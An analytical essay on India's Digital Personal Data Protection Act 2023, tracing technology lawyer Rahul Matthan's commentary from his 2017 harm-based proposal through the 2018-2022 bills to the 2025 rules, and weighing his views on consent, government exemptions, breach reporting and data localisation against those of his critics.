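# Rahul Matthan on India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023

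## Who Rahul Matthan is and what the law requires

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act) is India's first general data protection statute. It governs how companies and public bodies collect, use, share and delete digital information about identifiable people. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer in Bengaluru, has commented on the law at every stage of its making, mostly in his column for the business newspaper Mint, which he republishes in his newsletter Ex Machina.

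Matthan is a partner at Trilegal, a leading Indian law firm, and heads its technology, media and telecommunications practice, according to the notes to *Exploring India's Data Protection Law with Rahul Matthan* (2023), an episode of Interpreting India, a podcast from the research centre Carnegie India. Around 2011 he helped with an early draft of a privacy law that was never enacted. He later served on the Kris Gopalakrishnan committee, which advised the government on non-personal data, which does not identify anyone. In 2017 he was a fellow at the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank.

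Trilegal's clients include companies regulated by the DPDP Act, which is relevant when reading Matthan's columns. Those clients gain from a light law, but a law firm's data protection practice gains from a demanding one. In 2017 he also proposed a scheme with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, which someone merely speaking for those clients would be unlikely to suggest.

### From the privacy judgment to the 2025 rules

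The law took eight years to reach its present form.

- **August 2017:** In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, nine judges of the Supreme Court hold that privacy is a fundamental right.
- **July 2018:** A committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, publishes a draft bill.
- **December 2019:** The government introduces its own version in Parliament.
- **December 2021:** A parliamentary committee reports on the bill.
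- **August 2022:** The government withdraws it.
- **November 2022:** The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) publishes a new draft on a different plan.
- **August 2023:** Parliament passes the DPDP Act, which receives the president's assent on 11 August.
- **January 2025:** MeitY publishes draft rules to fill in the Act.
- **November 2025:** MeitY issues the final rules and fixes the dates on which the Act takes effect.

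The drafts changed most sharply in 2022. The earlier bills followed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and would have created a powerful regulator with authority to write detailed regulations. Anirudh Burman of Carnegie India traces the drafts in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law* (2023) and calls the 2023 Act more modest, with fewer obligations for businesses and fewer protections for consumers.

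MeitY's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025) brings the Act into force in three stages. The definitions, the government's rule-making powers and the provisions establishing the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose penalties, took effect at once. Registration of consent managers, the intermediaries through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent, followed after a year. Nearly everything a company must do under the Act starts after eighteen months, in May 2027. Sources differ by a day on the exact date. The footnote to the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), counts from 13 November 2025, while *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, counts from publication in the Gazette on 14 November and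 arrives at 14 May 2027. Until May 2027, the Information Technology Act 2000 and a set of privacy rules from 2011 still apply, as the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Data protection laws in India* explains.

Four days after the rules came out, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he was discussing with industry whether to cut the compliance period from eighteen months to twelve, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from a privacy professionals' association. On 22 January 2026 MeitY put a narrower proposal to Meta, Google, Apple and others. According to Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026), the provisions on transfers abroad and on government requests for information would take effect immediately, a rule on retaining data for government access after three months, and the extra duties of the largest data users after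 twelve. The think tank objected that small firms lacked the money to meet sudden mandates.

The proposal does not seem to have been adopted. The cross-border transfer rule was one of the rules that MeitY had wanted to start immediately, but in September 2026 Dhumal complained, in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, that lawyers were redrafting contracts as though it were already in force. A government order later that year dealt instead with data audits and with consent for children and people with disabilities, as India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reported. On 29 November 2026, Mohan's *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* still gave May 2027 for full enforcement.

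Since 13 November 2026, anyone who wants to operate as a consent manager has been able to apply to the Board for registration, as Verma (2026) notes in *DPDP Dilemma*. But the Board had nobody in place to decide on registrations. MeitY had invited applications for a chairperson and four members only that May, and it had not completed the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

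### How the Act works

Under the Act, a "data fiduciary" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a "data principal" is the person the data is about. The equivalents in European law are the controller and the data subject. The Act covers digital data, including digitised paper records, and applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India. It does not cover personal data that people have themselves made public, such as what a blogger writes about her own life.

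A fiduciary may process personal data only if the person consents or the use is on a statutory list. To get consent, the fiduciary must first give notice under section 5, telling the person what data it wants and for what purpose, how to withdraw consent or raise a grievance, and how to complain to the Board. The person may ask to read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule.

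The consent that follows must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it extends only to data necessary for the stated purpose. This is strict on paper. In one of the statute's illustrations, a telemedicine app asks a user for permission to process her data for its service and to read her phone's contact list, and she agrees to both. Her consent counts only for the first, because a medical consultation does not need her contacts. A user may withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. If a dispute arises, the fiduciary must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent.

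Section 7 lists nine uses that need no consent, under the heading "certain legitimate uses". The broadest covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose without objecting to its use, as when a customer gives a pharmacy her number so that it can text her a receipt. Several others allow the state to use data to pay benefits, issue licences, carry out its legal functions and protect national security. The rest cover legally required disclosures, court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and employment. The list is closed, and Indian companies have no equivalent of "legitimate interest", an open-ended ground in European law that lets an organisation process data without consent when its interest outweighs the harm to the person.

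Whichever legal basis it relies on, the fiduciary must keep the data secure and report any breach to the Board and to each person affected. It must keep data accurate if it will use the data to make a decision about someone. It must also erase data once the data has served its purpose or the person withdraws consent, unless another law requires it to keep the records. Mohan presents this as a conflict with the anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks keep transaction records for five years. The Act's text on India Code largely resolves the conflict, since one of its illustrations describes a bank lawfully keeping a former customer's identity records for ten years. Banks still have to work out which rule applies to each copy of a record.

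A fiduciary needs verifiable consent from a parent to process the data of anyone under eighteen, and may not track children or target advertising at them. The government may designate some fiduciaries as "significant data fiduciaries" based on the volume or risk of their processing. These fiduciaries must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent data auditor, and carry out periodic impact assessments.

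People have the right to get a summary of their data, to have it corrected or erased, and to take grievances first to the fiduciary and then to the Board. The Board can investigate, issue directions and impose penalties, but it cannot write regulations. Appeals go to the existing telecom tribunal. The government appoints the Board's members for two-year terms and can exempt state agencies from the whole Act on grounds such as security and public order. Burman finds this power to exempt agencies hard to justify, because a separate clause already relieves anyone investigating an offence of most duties. He also objects to section 17(5), which lets the government, during the Act's first five years, exempt any fiduciary from any provision for any length of time.

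The Act sets maximum penalties but no minimums. The highest is 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, which was about $30.5 million when Parliament passed the Act.

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | 250 crore rupees |
| Failing to report a data breach | 200 crore rupees |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | 200 crore rupees |
| Breaking the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | 150 crore rupees |
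| Most other breaches by organisations | 50 crore rupees |
| Breach of a data principal's own duties, such as not filing frivolous complaints | 10,000 rupees |

The Board may impose a penalty only where it finds the breach "significant", and it must weigh the gravity of the breach, any gain from it and the likely effect of the fine. The maximum fine is still large by Indian standards. Mohan notes that the Reserve Bank of India's penalties in one year totalled 53.78 crore rupees across 353 cases, less than a quarter of a single maximum fine under the Act.

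None of this money goes to the person harmed. Section 34 sends every penalty to the government's general account, and section 39 bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Board can decide. When the main provisions start, the Act will also delete section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which lets people claim compensation from a company whose negligence with sensitive data caused them loss. Unless mediation produces a settlement, a victim can hope for little more than seeing the company punished.

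### Matthan's position in 2017

Six years before the Act, Matthan had proposed a law built around harm. He explained it in a Founding Fuel interview, *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability* (10 August 2017). At the time, the Supreme Court had heard the privacy case but not yet ruled, and the Srikrishna committee was just starting work. His main example was lending. Some lenders had begun to judge applicants by their phone bills and online purchases. This helps people with no banking history get loans, but it also excludes some applicants who would have passed a conventional check. Under a consent-based law, a rejected applicant has a complaint only if the lender used her data without permission, so if she clicked "accept", she has no complaint even about a poor inference.

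Matthan thought that clicking to consent meant very little. People do not read privacy policies, and refusing one is hardly a choice when all their friends are on WhatsApp. Even a careful reader cannot foresee what happens when a company combines the fitness, shopping and location data she agreed to share separately. Machine learning makes this worse, because an algorithm can find something deeply personal in innocuous data that nobody had to ask permission for.

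The last argument is the strongest, because clearer notices might reduce fatigue but cannot help where the law requires no notice. The DPDP Act partly addresses this problem. Its definition of personal data covers any data about an identifiable individual. That should include an inference once a company attaches it to a known person, but not the anonymous data from which the company learned the pattern. In *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector*, a Takshashila submission to the telecom regulator in October 2017, Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri asked for a wider definition. It would have included anonymised aggregate data that someone could turn back into personal data by adding further filters.

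His remedy was to make organisations answer for harm whether or not the person had agreed. Companies would not need prior consent to collect or process data, but notice and purpose limitation, the rule that data may be used only for the purpose stated at collection, would no longer protect them from liability. "I am only concerned about whether there will be harm," he told Founding Fuel. He counted financial loss, damage to reputation and the manipulation of people's choices as harm. Companies would also be liable for unintended harm, such as that caused by an algorithm that turned out to be biased against women.

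If data had passed through several companies, they would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could pursue any one of them for the whole loss. This was meant to make each company anonymise data rigorously before passing it on. Fines could reach 5% of global turnover, which would be much harsher on large companies than the Act's fixed ceilings and more lenient on small ones. The 5% cap equals the Act's maximum of 250 crore rupees at a turnover of about 5,000 crore.

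Matthan's scheme still had a role for consent. He wanted people to be able to switch off a particular use of their data once they learned how it was affecting them, and he thought the consent system of IndiaStack, India's set of shared digital public services, could be used for this. The submission to the regulator moves back towards the ordinary consent model. Its principle of "autonomy" gives each person the power to decide how much data a company may collect, process, disclose or transfer, and people could probably exercise that power over collection only if companies asked them first.

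The two texts also differ on fault, and this difference matters more. In the interview, a company's only defence is that it did not cause the harm. In the submission, it escapes liability if it proves that it took due care, except after a security breach, for which it is liable even if nobody suffers harm. If a lender tested its model thoroughly and the model still turned away creditworthy women, they would have a claim under the interview's version but probably not under the submission's. The submission therefore gives up part of the idea that harm alone is enough for liability, though it still favours the individual more than ordinary negligence law does, because the company has to prove its care.

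Either version needs someone to discover the harm, and Matthan and colleagues accept that the person harmed usually cannot. They assign the task to "learned intermediaries", private auditors whom the government would certify and supervise. Companies would first publish the queries they run on their databases, so that an auditor could spot a bank searching loan applicants by caste. The auditor would then compare an algorithm's inputs with its outputs without examining how it works inside. The company might have to reveal the algorithm itself, but only if the results looked harmful. The auditors' main job would be to correct problems, and the submission suggests adding random noise to the processing as one way to blur a bias. That seems optimistic, since noise blurs accurate patterns as well as unfair ones.

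A Data Commissioner would back up the auditors, with powers to set and update standards, investigate, decide whether harm had occurred and order redress. The Board can investigate but cannot set standards. The Act also gives auditors a narrower role. Only significant data fiduciaries need one, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the Act, not whether their processing harmed anyone.

Matthan expected large international companies to adjust easily because they already met strict standards elsewhere. He expected small and medium-sized firms to feel the cost most, with a data audit on top of their annual financial one. He thought they should bear it because they profit from data and because he expected some of the worst leaks to come from them. Section 17(3) of the Act, however, lets the government exempt startups and other fiduciaries it chooses from the duties of notice, accuracy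 and erasure.

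## How the law should be drafted: Matthan on the bills of 2018 to 2022

### The 2018 draft

The Srikrishna committee gave the government its draft bill on 27 July 2018, about a year after Matthan argued for a law built around harm. The draft was based on consent instead. A company could process data without consent only on listed grounds, such as a medical emergency, and it needed explicit consent for "sensitive" data, which included passwords, biometrics, caste and religious belief. A new Data Protection Authority would write regulations for each sector, impose fines and award compensation. *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018*, a brief by the non-profit PRS Legislative Research, also describes a duty to keep a copy of all personal data in India. Matthan later objected to localisation by default in *We need a cost-benefit analysis of data localization*.

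Four years later, in an interview for BQ Prime's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022*, he recalled his first reaction to the draft: "Why are you giving us something so complex?" India was only starting out in data protection, and the committee had given it a GDPR-style law. He said each later draft was more complex than the last.

In the last of three Mint columns on the draft, Matthan (2018) praised the committee for recognising that companies analysing very large data sets often learn what the data is good for only after collecting it. They therefore cannot state a purpose in advance. But the bill kept the usual limits on purpose and collection, and Matthan found nothing in the committee's report that resolved the difficulty.

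Matthan would have relaxed some duties for companies that remove identifying details from their data. The draft exempted only irreversibly anonymised data, which he doubted was possible, since machine learning can draw personal insights even from thoroughly anonymised data. He wanted to exempt any company that could show that its use of a data set identified nobody, and to make it responsible for improving its methods as re-identification techniques advanced. That could work for data a company keeps, but would work less well for data it has sold or published, because it cannot upgrade copies that others hold.

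Matthan worried most about the draft's definition of harm, which included denying someone a service as the result of "an evaluative decision". He argued that lenders using machine learning had brought thousands of people into the banking system, and that they could not do this without turning some applicants down. He thought only unfair refusals should count as harm. The definition was broad, but Matthan seems to have overstated its effect, because a refused loan alone would not have been grounds for a complaint. According to PRS Legislative Research, a person could complain only if a company had violated the bill and the violation had caused harm or might do so.

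Matthan did like the draft's data trust score. An auditor registered with the Authority would examine how a company handled data and could give it a rating. The company would then have to display the rating in its privacy notice, as Dataquest's *Indian PDPB 2019* explains. Like the "learned intermediaries" in his 2017 scheme, the score relies on an expert to check what ordinary users cannot.

The audit behind the score considered a company's data breaches and how promptly it reported them, but the draft let the company decide whether a breach was harmful enough to report. PRS Legislative Research saw a conflict of interest, since a company could protect its public score by not reporting a breach. The 2019 bill kept the score, but the Act does not include it.

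### The withdrawal of the 2019 bill

The government's December 2019 bill kept the general plan of the 2018 draft, and the parliamentary committee that reported on the bill two years later wanted to add to it. The committee thought personal and non-personal data could not be cleanly separated, so it proposed one law and one regulator for both. It also wanted companies to report every personal data breach within 72 hours, even if the breach was unlikely to hurt anyone, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*.

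When the government withdrew the bill in August 2022, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the committee had recommended 81 amendments to a bill of 99 sections, as reported in JURIST's *Indian government withdraws data protection bill from parliament* (2022). In a column that month, Matthan welcomed the withdrawal as a chance to start again. The bill required a privacy notice with 13 items, and he thought its rules on social media and non-personal data did not belong in a data protection law. Carnegie India's *Withdrawal of proposed data protection law is pragmatic move* (2022) likewise argued that a privacy bill had grown into omnibus legislation.

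These were good reasons to change the bill but weaker reasons to abandon it, because Parliament could have shortened the notice and deleted the extra subjects without starting again. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, was worried about the delay. In a letter to the minister, *Concerned about the withdrawal of the Data Protection Bill, 2021* (2022), it pointed out that five years had passed since the Supreme Court's privacy judgment and four since the Srikrishna report.

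Starting again did not bring protection sooner. The parliamentary committee had wanted its whole law in force within 24 months, so a bill passed in late 2022 could have taken full effect by late 2024. Companies do not have to meet the main duties of the simpler Act until May 2027, though the government might have delayed the older bill too.

### The argument for a short law

The draft that MeitY published in November 2022 had about 30 clauses, compared with more than 90 in earlier versions. Matthan defended it to BQ Prime and in The Economic Times' podcast episode *Data protection bill* (2022), which also featured the Supreme Court lawyer N. S. Nappinai, one of the draft's harshest critics.

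Matthan argued partly that detailed law dates quickly. Because legislators cannot keep up with technology, he thought they should enact principles that can be applied through "agile governance" as circumstances change. He also thought India lacked the institutions that a detailed law depends on. He later wrote in *The new data bill will mark a paradigm shift* (2023), a Hindustan Times article, that neither companies nor the government had the staff and systems that are common elsewhere. His advice on the podcast was to "start simple, and ratchet your way up".

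Matthan also argued that every new duty helps to protect large technology companies from their rivals, because they can pay for whatever compliance a law requires and small companies cannot. This was a change from 2017, when he expected small firms to feel the cost of data audits most but thought they should bear it anyway. The 2018 draft offered small firms very little relief. Its exemption covered businesses that had a turnover below 20 lakh (2 million) rupees and processed the data of fewer than 100 people by hand, so almost no firm with an app would qualify.

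Matthan added that large companies could flout the law because the 2022 draft's maximum penalty of 500 crore rupees was "pocket change" to them. But this is an argument against the draft he was defending, since the 2018 version had set the penalty for unfair processing at 4% of worldwide turnover, which grows with the company. The Act kept fixed ceilings and halved the highest one.

Critics replied that the draft had only moved the detail into rules. In *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022 does not satisfy the Supreme Court's Puttaswamy principles*, an analysis for the Internet Freedom Foundation, Singh and Malhotra counted 18 uses of the phrase "as may be prescribed", each leaving something for the ministry to fill in later. Nappinai thought this was bad for businesses as well as individuals. She said a developer could read the draft ten times and still not know what an app had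 to avoid, and that the government could keep changing the rules without returning to Parliament.

Her objection is serious because principles only help a small firm if someone tells it what they require. The 2018 draft had a smaller version of this problem. It required "fair and reasonable" processing without defining the phrase, and PRS Legislative Research warned that companies in the same industry might follow different standards. The draft did, however, provide for an Authority that could issue regulations.

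The Act is the simple statute Matthan wanted, but the agile governance that was supposed to go with it is not yet in place. He expected much of the guidance on the 2022 bill to come from the Data Protection Board, but under the Act the Board cannot write regulations, and in mid-November 2026 it still had no members.

The Board's independence is a related concern. Under the 2019 bill, a selection panel of only government officials would have chosen the Authority's members. The parliamentary committee's version added the attorney general and an independent expert to the panel, a limited improvement according to The Wire's *What the JPC Report on the Data Protection Bill Gets Right and Wrong*. Under both the 2022 draft and the Act, the government appoints the Board's members.

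### Sensitive data and deemed consent

The 2022 draft dropped the separate category of sensitive data. Matthan defended the change, again arguing that India should take one step at a time. He told The Economic Times that India was not yet protecting ordinary personal data, so it made little sense to worry about the additional harm from leaving out a higher tier. Nappinai answered that a law with a single category should give all data the stronger protection, including shorter retention and better security. That would be safer, but a shop would have to protect a list of phone numbers as strictly as a hospital protects its records, and Matthan wanted small firms to avoid that kind of burden.

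Matthan's argument does not address the draft's deletion of section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which let people claim compensation for negligence with sensitive data. He was right that companies widely ignored the privacy rules made under that Act, but people still had a weak remedy. Like the draft, the DPDP Act has no separate category for sensitive data, although the government considers the sensitivity of a company's data, among other factors, when it designates significant data fiduciaries.

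The dispute over "deemed consent" was partly about the name. Clause 8 of the draft listed situations in which the law would treat people as having consented even though nobody had asked them. In the draft's example, a customer gives a restaurant her mobile number when she books a table. Matthan explained that the restaurant could call her about the reservation, but could not use the number for promotions or sell it to a marketing agency. He admitted the term sounded "deeply creepy", but thought the clause was much closer to the "legitimate interest" ground in European law.

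Matthan welcomed this because he thought earlier drafts had relied too heavily on consent and the later ones had made it the only ground for processing. The 2018 draft, at least, did allow other grounds. Besides its other exceptions, it let the Authority approve processing without consent for purposes such as fraud detection and credit scoring.

Nappinai found the restaurant example alarming. She argued that if the customer gives her number only to book a table, her consent ends with the booking and deemed consent is unnecessary. She took the example as a sign that the drafters wanted to let the restaurant do more with the number. Singh and Malhotra objected that the clause covered very broad situations, including employment, and that people could not withdraw consent they had never given.

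Matthan's reading of the example was sensible, but the draft's wording did not guarantee it. The test in the clause was whether the customer would reasonably be expected to provide her number, not what she would expect the restaurant to do with it. The Act dropped the phrase "deemed consent", and its ground for volunteered data covers only the purpose for which the person gave the data. This is close to what Matthan said the draft already meant, and it answers much of Nappinai's criticism. But the Act also removed the government's power to add other "fair and reasonable" purposes, and with it the part of clause 8 that came closest to legitimate interest.

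Matthan's defence did not solve a further problem with consent. The draft allowed a company to refuse service to anyone who withheld consent, even if the service did not need the data. Nappinai compared this to WhatsApp, which gave Indian users a take-it-or-leave-it privacy policy while Europeans could opt out. Matthan had himself cited WhatsApp in 2017 as an example of how little choice people had. He told BQ Prime that people would go on clicking "accept" without thinking, as they had under the GDPR, but that a law with real penalties would still make them safer. The Act's rule that consent covers only necessary data should help, if the Board enforces it.

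### Portability, compensation and terminology

Matthan was disappointed that the 2022 draft had no right to data portability, which lets a person move her data from one company to another. The 2018 draft had included one, and the parliamentary committee had wanted to strengthen it by stopping companies from refusing on the grounds of trade secrets. Matthan thought the omission especially odd because India had already built systems for transferring data with a person's consent. The Act also omits the right. It provides for consent managers, which Matthan says take portability further than any other country has, but without the right a person has no general power to make a reluctant company hand over her data in reusable form.

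He also wanted compensation for people harmed by misuse of their data, since under the draft they "don't really get anything out of it". He did not want to limit compensation to data breaches, most of which he considered innocuous. He joked that a thief who stole someone's login for a food delivery app might order a pizza. Nappinai thought the breach itself should count as harm, because a person whose card details leak has to replace the card even if no thief uses it. Her approach would be easier for victims, who often cannot trace a later loss to a particular leak, but it would make companies pay for many breaches that do little damage.

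Matthan called the draft's definition of harm balanced. The definition no longer included the refusals of service that had troubled him in 2018. But Access Now's *Submission on India's draft digital data protection bill 2022* criticized it for also leaving out mental injury and loss of reputation. Matthan himself had counted damage to reputation as harm in 2017. The Act does not define harm or provide the compensation he wanted.

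His third request was for standard terminology. The Srikrishna committee had chosen "data fiduciary" because it believed that a company has a fiduciary relationship with the person whose data it holds, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*. In ordinary law, a fiduciary such as a trustee must put the other person's interests first. The Act kept the committee's terms but imposed no such general duty, so the European term "controller" would have been more accurate.

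### Exemptions for the government

Clause 18(2)(a) of the 2022 draft caused the sharpest disagreement. It allowed the central government to exempt any "instrumentality" of the state from the whole law for reasons of national security, public order, friendly relations with other countries and a few similar aims.

Matthan replied that every data protection law has exemptions and that Article 23 of the GDPR uses almost identical language. Nappinai accepted the comparison for clause 18(1), which covered matters such as investigations and court proceedings, but not for clause 18(2), which she said let the government decide later whom to exempt and so override Parliament. The text of Article 23 supports her, since it requires a legislative measure that is necessary and proportionate. Matthan could have pointed out that the GDPR does not cover national security, but clause 18(2) also extended to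 public order.

He also considered the draft milder than its predecessors. The successive texts, as PRS Legislative Research and Singh and Malhotra describe them, suggest otherwise.

| Version | How a state body could escape the law | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | Processing for national security under a separate law | Processing still had to be fair, reasonable and secure |
| 2019 bill | Government order, where "necessary or expedient" | The order had to set out procedures, safeguards and oversight |
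| 2021 committee version | As in 2019 | The procedure also had to be "fair, just, reasonable, and proportionate" |
| 2022 draft | Government notification "in the interests of" the listed aims | No procedure or safeguards required |

The 2022 draft dropped the word "expedient", which had set a low standard, but it also dropped the requirement of necessity and every safeguard that the government would have had to include in its order. Section 17(2)(a) of the Act keeps this approach and goes slightly further by exempting the central government's own processing of any data that an exempt body passes to it.

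Matthan's better argument was that this wording didn't matter very much. The Constitution ranks above any statute, and since the *Puttaswamy* judgment the government has had to act reasonably whether or not the bill requires it. He told BQ Prime that people should "go to court" if the government abuses an exemption. This has worked at least once, when the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to link mobile phone numbers to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, as disproportionate.

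But going to court is slow, and it depends on people knowing what the government has done. The challenge to Aadhaar began in 2012, and the court took until 2017 just to confirm that privacy was a fundamental right. An agency exempt from the whole Act does not have to give notice, answer requests for access or report breaches, so the people affected may never learn they have something to challenge.

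Singh and Malhotra also dispute that a statute can safely leave safeguards to the Constitution. Under *Puttaswamy*, a law that restricts privacy must pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means, and they treat procedural safeguards as part of that test. On their reading, a bill that lets agencies escape every data protection duty without any safeguards may itself be unconstitutional. They go too far in treating almost every weakness of the draft as a constitutional defect, but their argument on exemptions is stronger than Matthan's, because the judgment he relies on can also be used against the exemption clause.

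The criticism has continued since the Act passed. Navadia (2026) argues that the Act's consent rules apply almost entirely to private companies, while the state avoids them through "a series of carefully drafted exits". Matthan's remedy is still available, because the Act's bar on civil suits does not prevent constitutional challenges in the High Courts or the Supreme Court.

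## Complying with the Act and its rules: what Matthan praised and faulted

Five days after the DPDP Act received the president's assent, Matthan wrote in a column called *We've Got Work To Do* that he would have changed many things in the Act. But Parliament had enacted it, so he thought it was time to stop the "hand-wringing" and apply it.

Matthan considered simple language the Act's defining virtue. The official text on India Code refers to every individual as "she" and explains many clauses through short examples. In one, a customer withdraws consent after paying for an order from an online shop. The shop may refuse new orders from her but must still deliver the one she paid for. Simple wording can still be vague. A small shop can understand the phrase "reasonable security safeguards" but cannot tell from it whether it must encrypt its customer list.

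Matthan also praised the voluntary undertaking, a promise to comply that can end a case. Suppose the Board investigates a retailer for making it hard to withdraw consent. At any stage, the retailer can offer to fix the process by a date the Board sets. If the Board accepts, section 32 bars further proceedings on whatever the promise covers, and the retailer pays no penalty. If the retailer breaks its promise, the Board can hold a hearing and impose any penalty it could have imposed for the original breach.

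An undertaking, in which a company promises the Board it will comply, could get problems fixed faster than a long inquiry would. But a company loses little by breaking the law and making that promise only once the Board investigates, because the penalty for breaking the promise is no higher than the one it avoided. The customer who complained has no say in whether the Board accepts the offer. Matthan was curious to see how the idea would fare, but the Board cannot accept undertakings until the main provisions start in May 2027. In August 2026, Chaudhary wrote in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts had already begun referring litigants to the Board, and described it as absent in fact.

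Few of the opinion pieces Matthan read that week had anything good to say about the Act, and he called the response "petulant". JURIST's *India's Data Protection Act Is More About the Processing of Personal Data* (2023) was typical, stating its complaint in the title. Matthan replied that legislators have to reconcile opposing interests and cannot enact anyone's ideal law. That explains why a law disappoints people, but it does not answer their specific objections, such as those to the government's exemptions. Parliament also passed the bill within about a week of its introduction, which left little time to reconcile those interests.

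### Where a company should start

Matthan (2025), in *India's new data protection law*, observed that most businesses had waited for the final rules before acting and now worried that eighteen months was too short. He still thought the Act "relatively straightforward" and recommended that clients begin with an inventory that lists every field in their databases, notes what each contains and marks those with personally identifiable information.

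This is a quick way to start, but it misses personal data in emails, security camera footage and spreadsheets on laptops. Checking fields one at a time can also mislead, because the Act covers any data about a person who is identifiable "by or in relation to" it. A list of delivery times identifies nobody, but it becomes personal data once the company stores each time beside a customer's name.

*Preparing for the DPDPA*, Trilegal's guide for clients (Matthan, Narendran and colleagues, 2025), recommends a broader inventory that includes departments such as human resources, accounting and procurement. It also advises companies to record the purpose of each use. The company then has to match each use to consent or to the Act's list of legitimate uses. If it obtained consent before the new provisions start, it may keep using the data but must send a fresh notice. Matthan is one of twenty contributors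 to the guide, so it represents the firm's view more than his own.

### Security safeguards

Matthan welcomed most of the draft rules of January 2025. In *The Digital Data Protection*, his Mint column that month, he found them detailed enough to give businesses clarity without making compliance cumbersome (Matthan 2025). His exceptions were the rules on data breaches and on the duties of significant data fiduciaries, where he thought the government had exceeded its brief. The government received 6,915 comments on the draft, according to PIB, its press office. But the final rules were "more or less similar" to the draft, according to IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era*, and the provisions Matthan objected to largely survived.

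Section 8(5) of the Act requires only "reasonable security safeguards". Rule 6 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) keeps the draft's seven minimum measures:

- protecting the data itself, for example by encryption or masking
- controlling access to computers
- logging and reviewing who opens the data
- keeping backups or other means of continuing after a loss
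- retaining logs and personal data for a year to help investigate breaches
- putting security terms in contracts with outside processors
- adopting technical and organisational measures to make the safeguards work

In the newsletter version of his column, *The DPDP Rules*, Matthan objected to requiring every company to take all seven measures, whatever its circumstances. He would have let each company decide what was reasonable, and he expected the requirement to burden small companies most.

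The rule is more flexible than he suggested. It requires "appropriate" protection and gives encryption only as an example, so a small shop might comply with simpler methods. Logging is harder to scale down, because a shop that keeps customer records in a shared spreadsheet may have no record of who opened it. The government's power to exempt startups under section 17(3) does not cover security or breach reporting. Only the temporary power in section 17(5) could relieve such businesses of those duties.

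The list at least gives small companies a starting point, which Nappinai had found missing from the 2022 draft. But the seven measures are a minimum, and a company that takes all of them could still face a penalty if the Board decides that the company's circumstances called for more.

### Reporting a breach

Matthan objected to the timing of breach notices. The Act requires notice "in the event of" a breach, but the rules require it once the company becomes aware of the breach. He pointed out that companies learn what has happened gradually.

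| Time | What the pharmacy knows | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Its database is receiving an unusual number of queries, from either an intruder or a faulty program | Decide whether it is already "aware" of a breach, a term the rules do not define |
| Hour 4 | Someone abroad has used an employee's password, which gives access to every customer's record | Send the Board a first description and notify affected customers, both "without delay" |
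| Hour 5 | It still cannot tell which records the intruder opened | Warn all 400,000 customers or wait for better information |
| Hour 30 | The logs show that the intruder opened 9,000 records | Tell the other 391,000 customers that the warning was a false alarm |
| Hour 76 | It understands how the intruder got in | Give the Board a detailed report, due 72 hours after it became aware at hour 4 |

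At hour 5, the pharmacy is safer warning everyone, because it faces a heavy penalty for failing to notify an affected customer but none for warning too many. Matthan expected most companies to over-report for this reason. People would panic at first and later ignore the warnings, while the Board would receive too many reports to act on the serious ones.

Early warning still lets a customer change her password or block her card before a thief uses it, and Rule 7 requires the company to tell her what precautions to take. Early notice also lets the Board order urgent measures in time to limit the damage. The rule allows for some of the uncertainty Matthan described. Companies notify customers "to the best of" their knowledge, and they can send the Board a brief description first and ask for more than 72 hours to supply the details.

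The Act's definition of a breach includes accidental loss of access to data, so a faulty program that wipes customer records can cause a reportable breach, just as a hacker can. Finding out whether a hacker or a malfunction is responsible is therefore not always as important as Matthan thought.

The deeper problem is that the duty has no threshold, so a company must report an email sent to one wrong address as well as the theft of a million passwords. European law requires notice to individuals only when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. A similar test in India would remove many of the trivial reports that concerned Matthan, but would also bring back the conflict of interest in the 2018 draft, since companies would again judge their own breaches. One compromise would be to report every breach to the Board but only serious ones to customers. That would spare customers needless warnings,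 though the Board would still have many reports to read.

### Data localisation

Matthan had opposed data localisation, the compulsory storage of data inside India, since the 2018 draft. Later drafts weakened the idea, and in August 2023 he called it a long and futile detour. The 2022 draft would have allowed transfers only to countries on an approved list. The Act instead lets companies send data to any country that the government has not barred, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary.

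Draft Rule 12(4) revived data localisation by letting the government specify kinds of personal data that significant data fiduciaries must keep in India, together with the traffic data about its movement. Matthan called this "sneaky", and his complaint has some basis in the Act. Section 16 lets the government restrict transfers to particular countries, whereas the rule can stop a category of data from leaving India at all. The rule seems to rely instead on section 10, which allows further measures for significant data fiduciaries if they are "consistent with the provisions of this Act". A company could argue that a complete ban on transfers is inconsistent with section 16, but the government could reply that section 10 exists to impose stricter duties on the riskiest companies.

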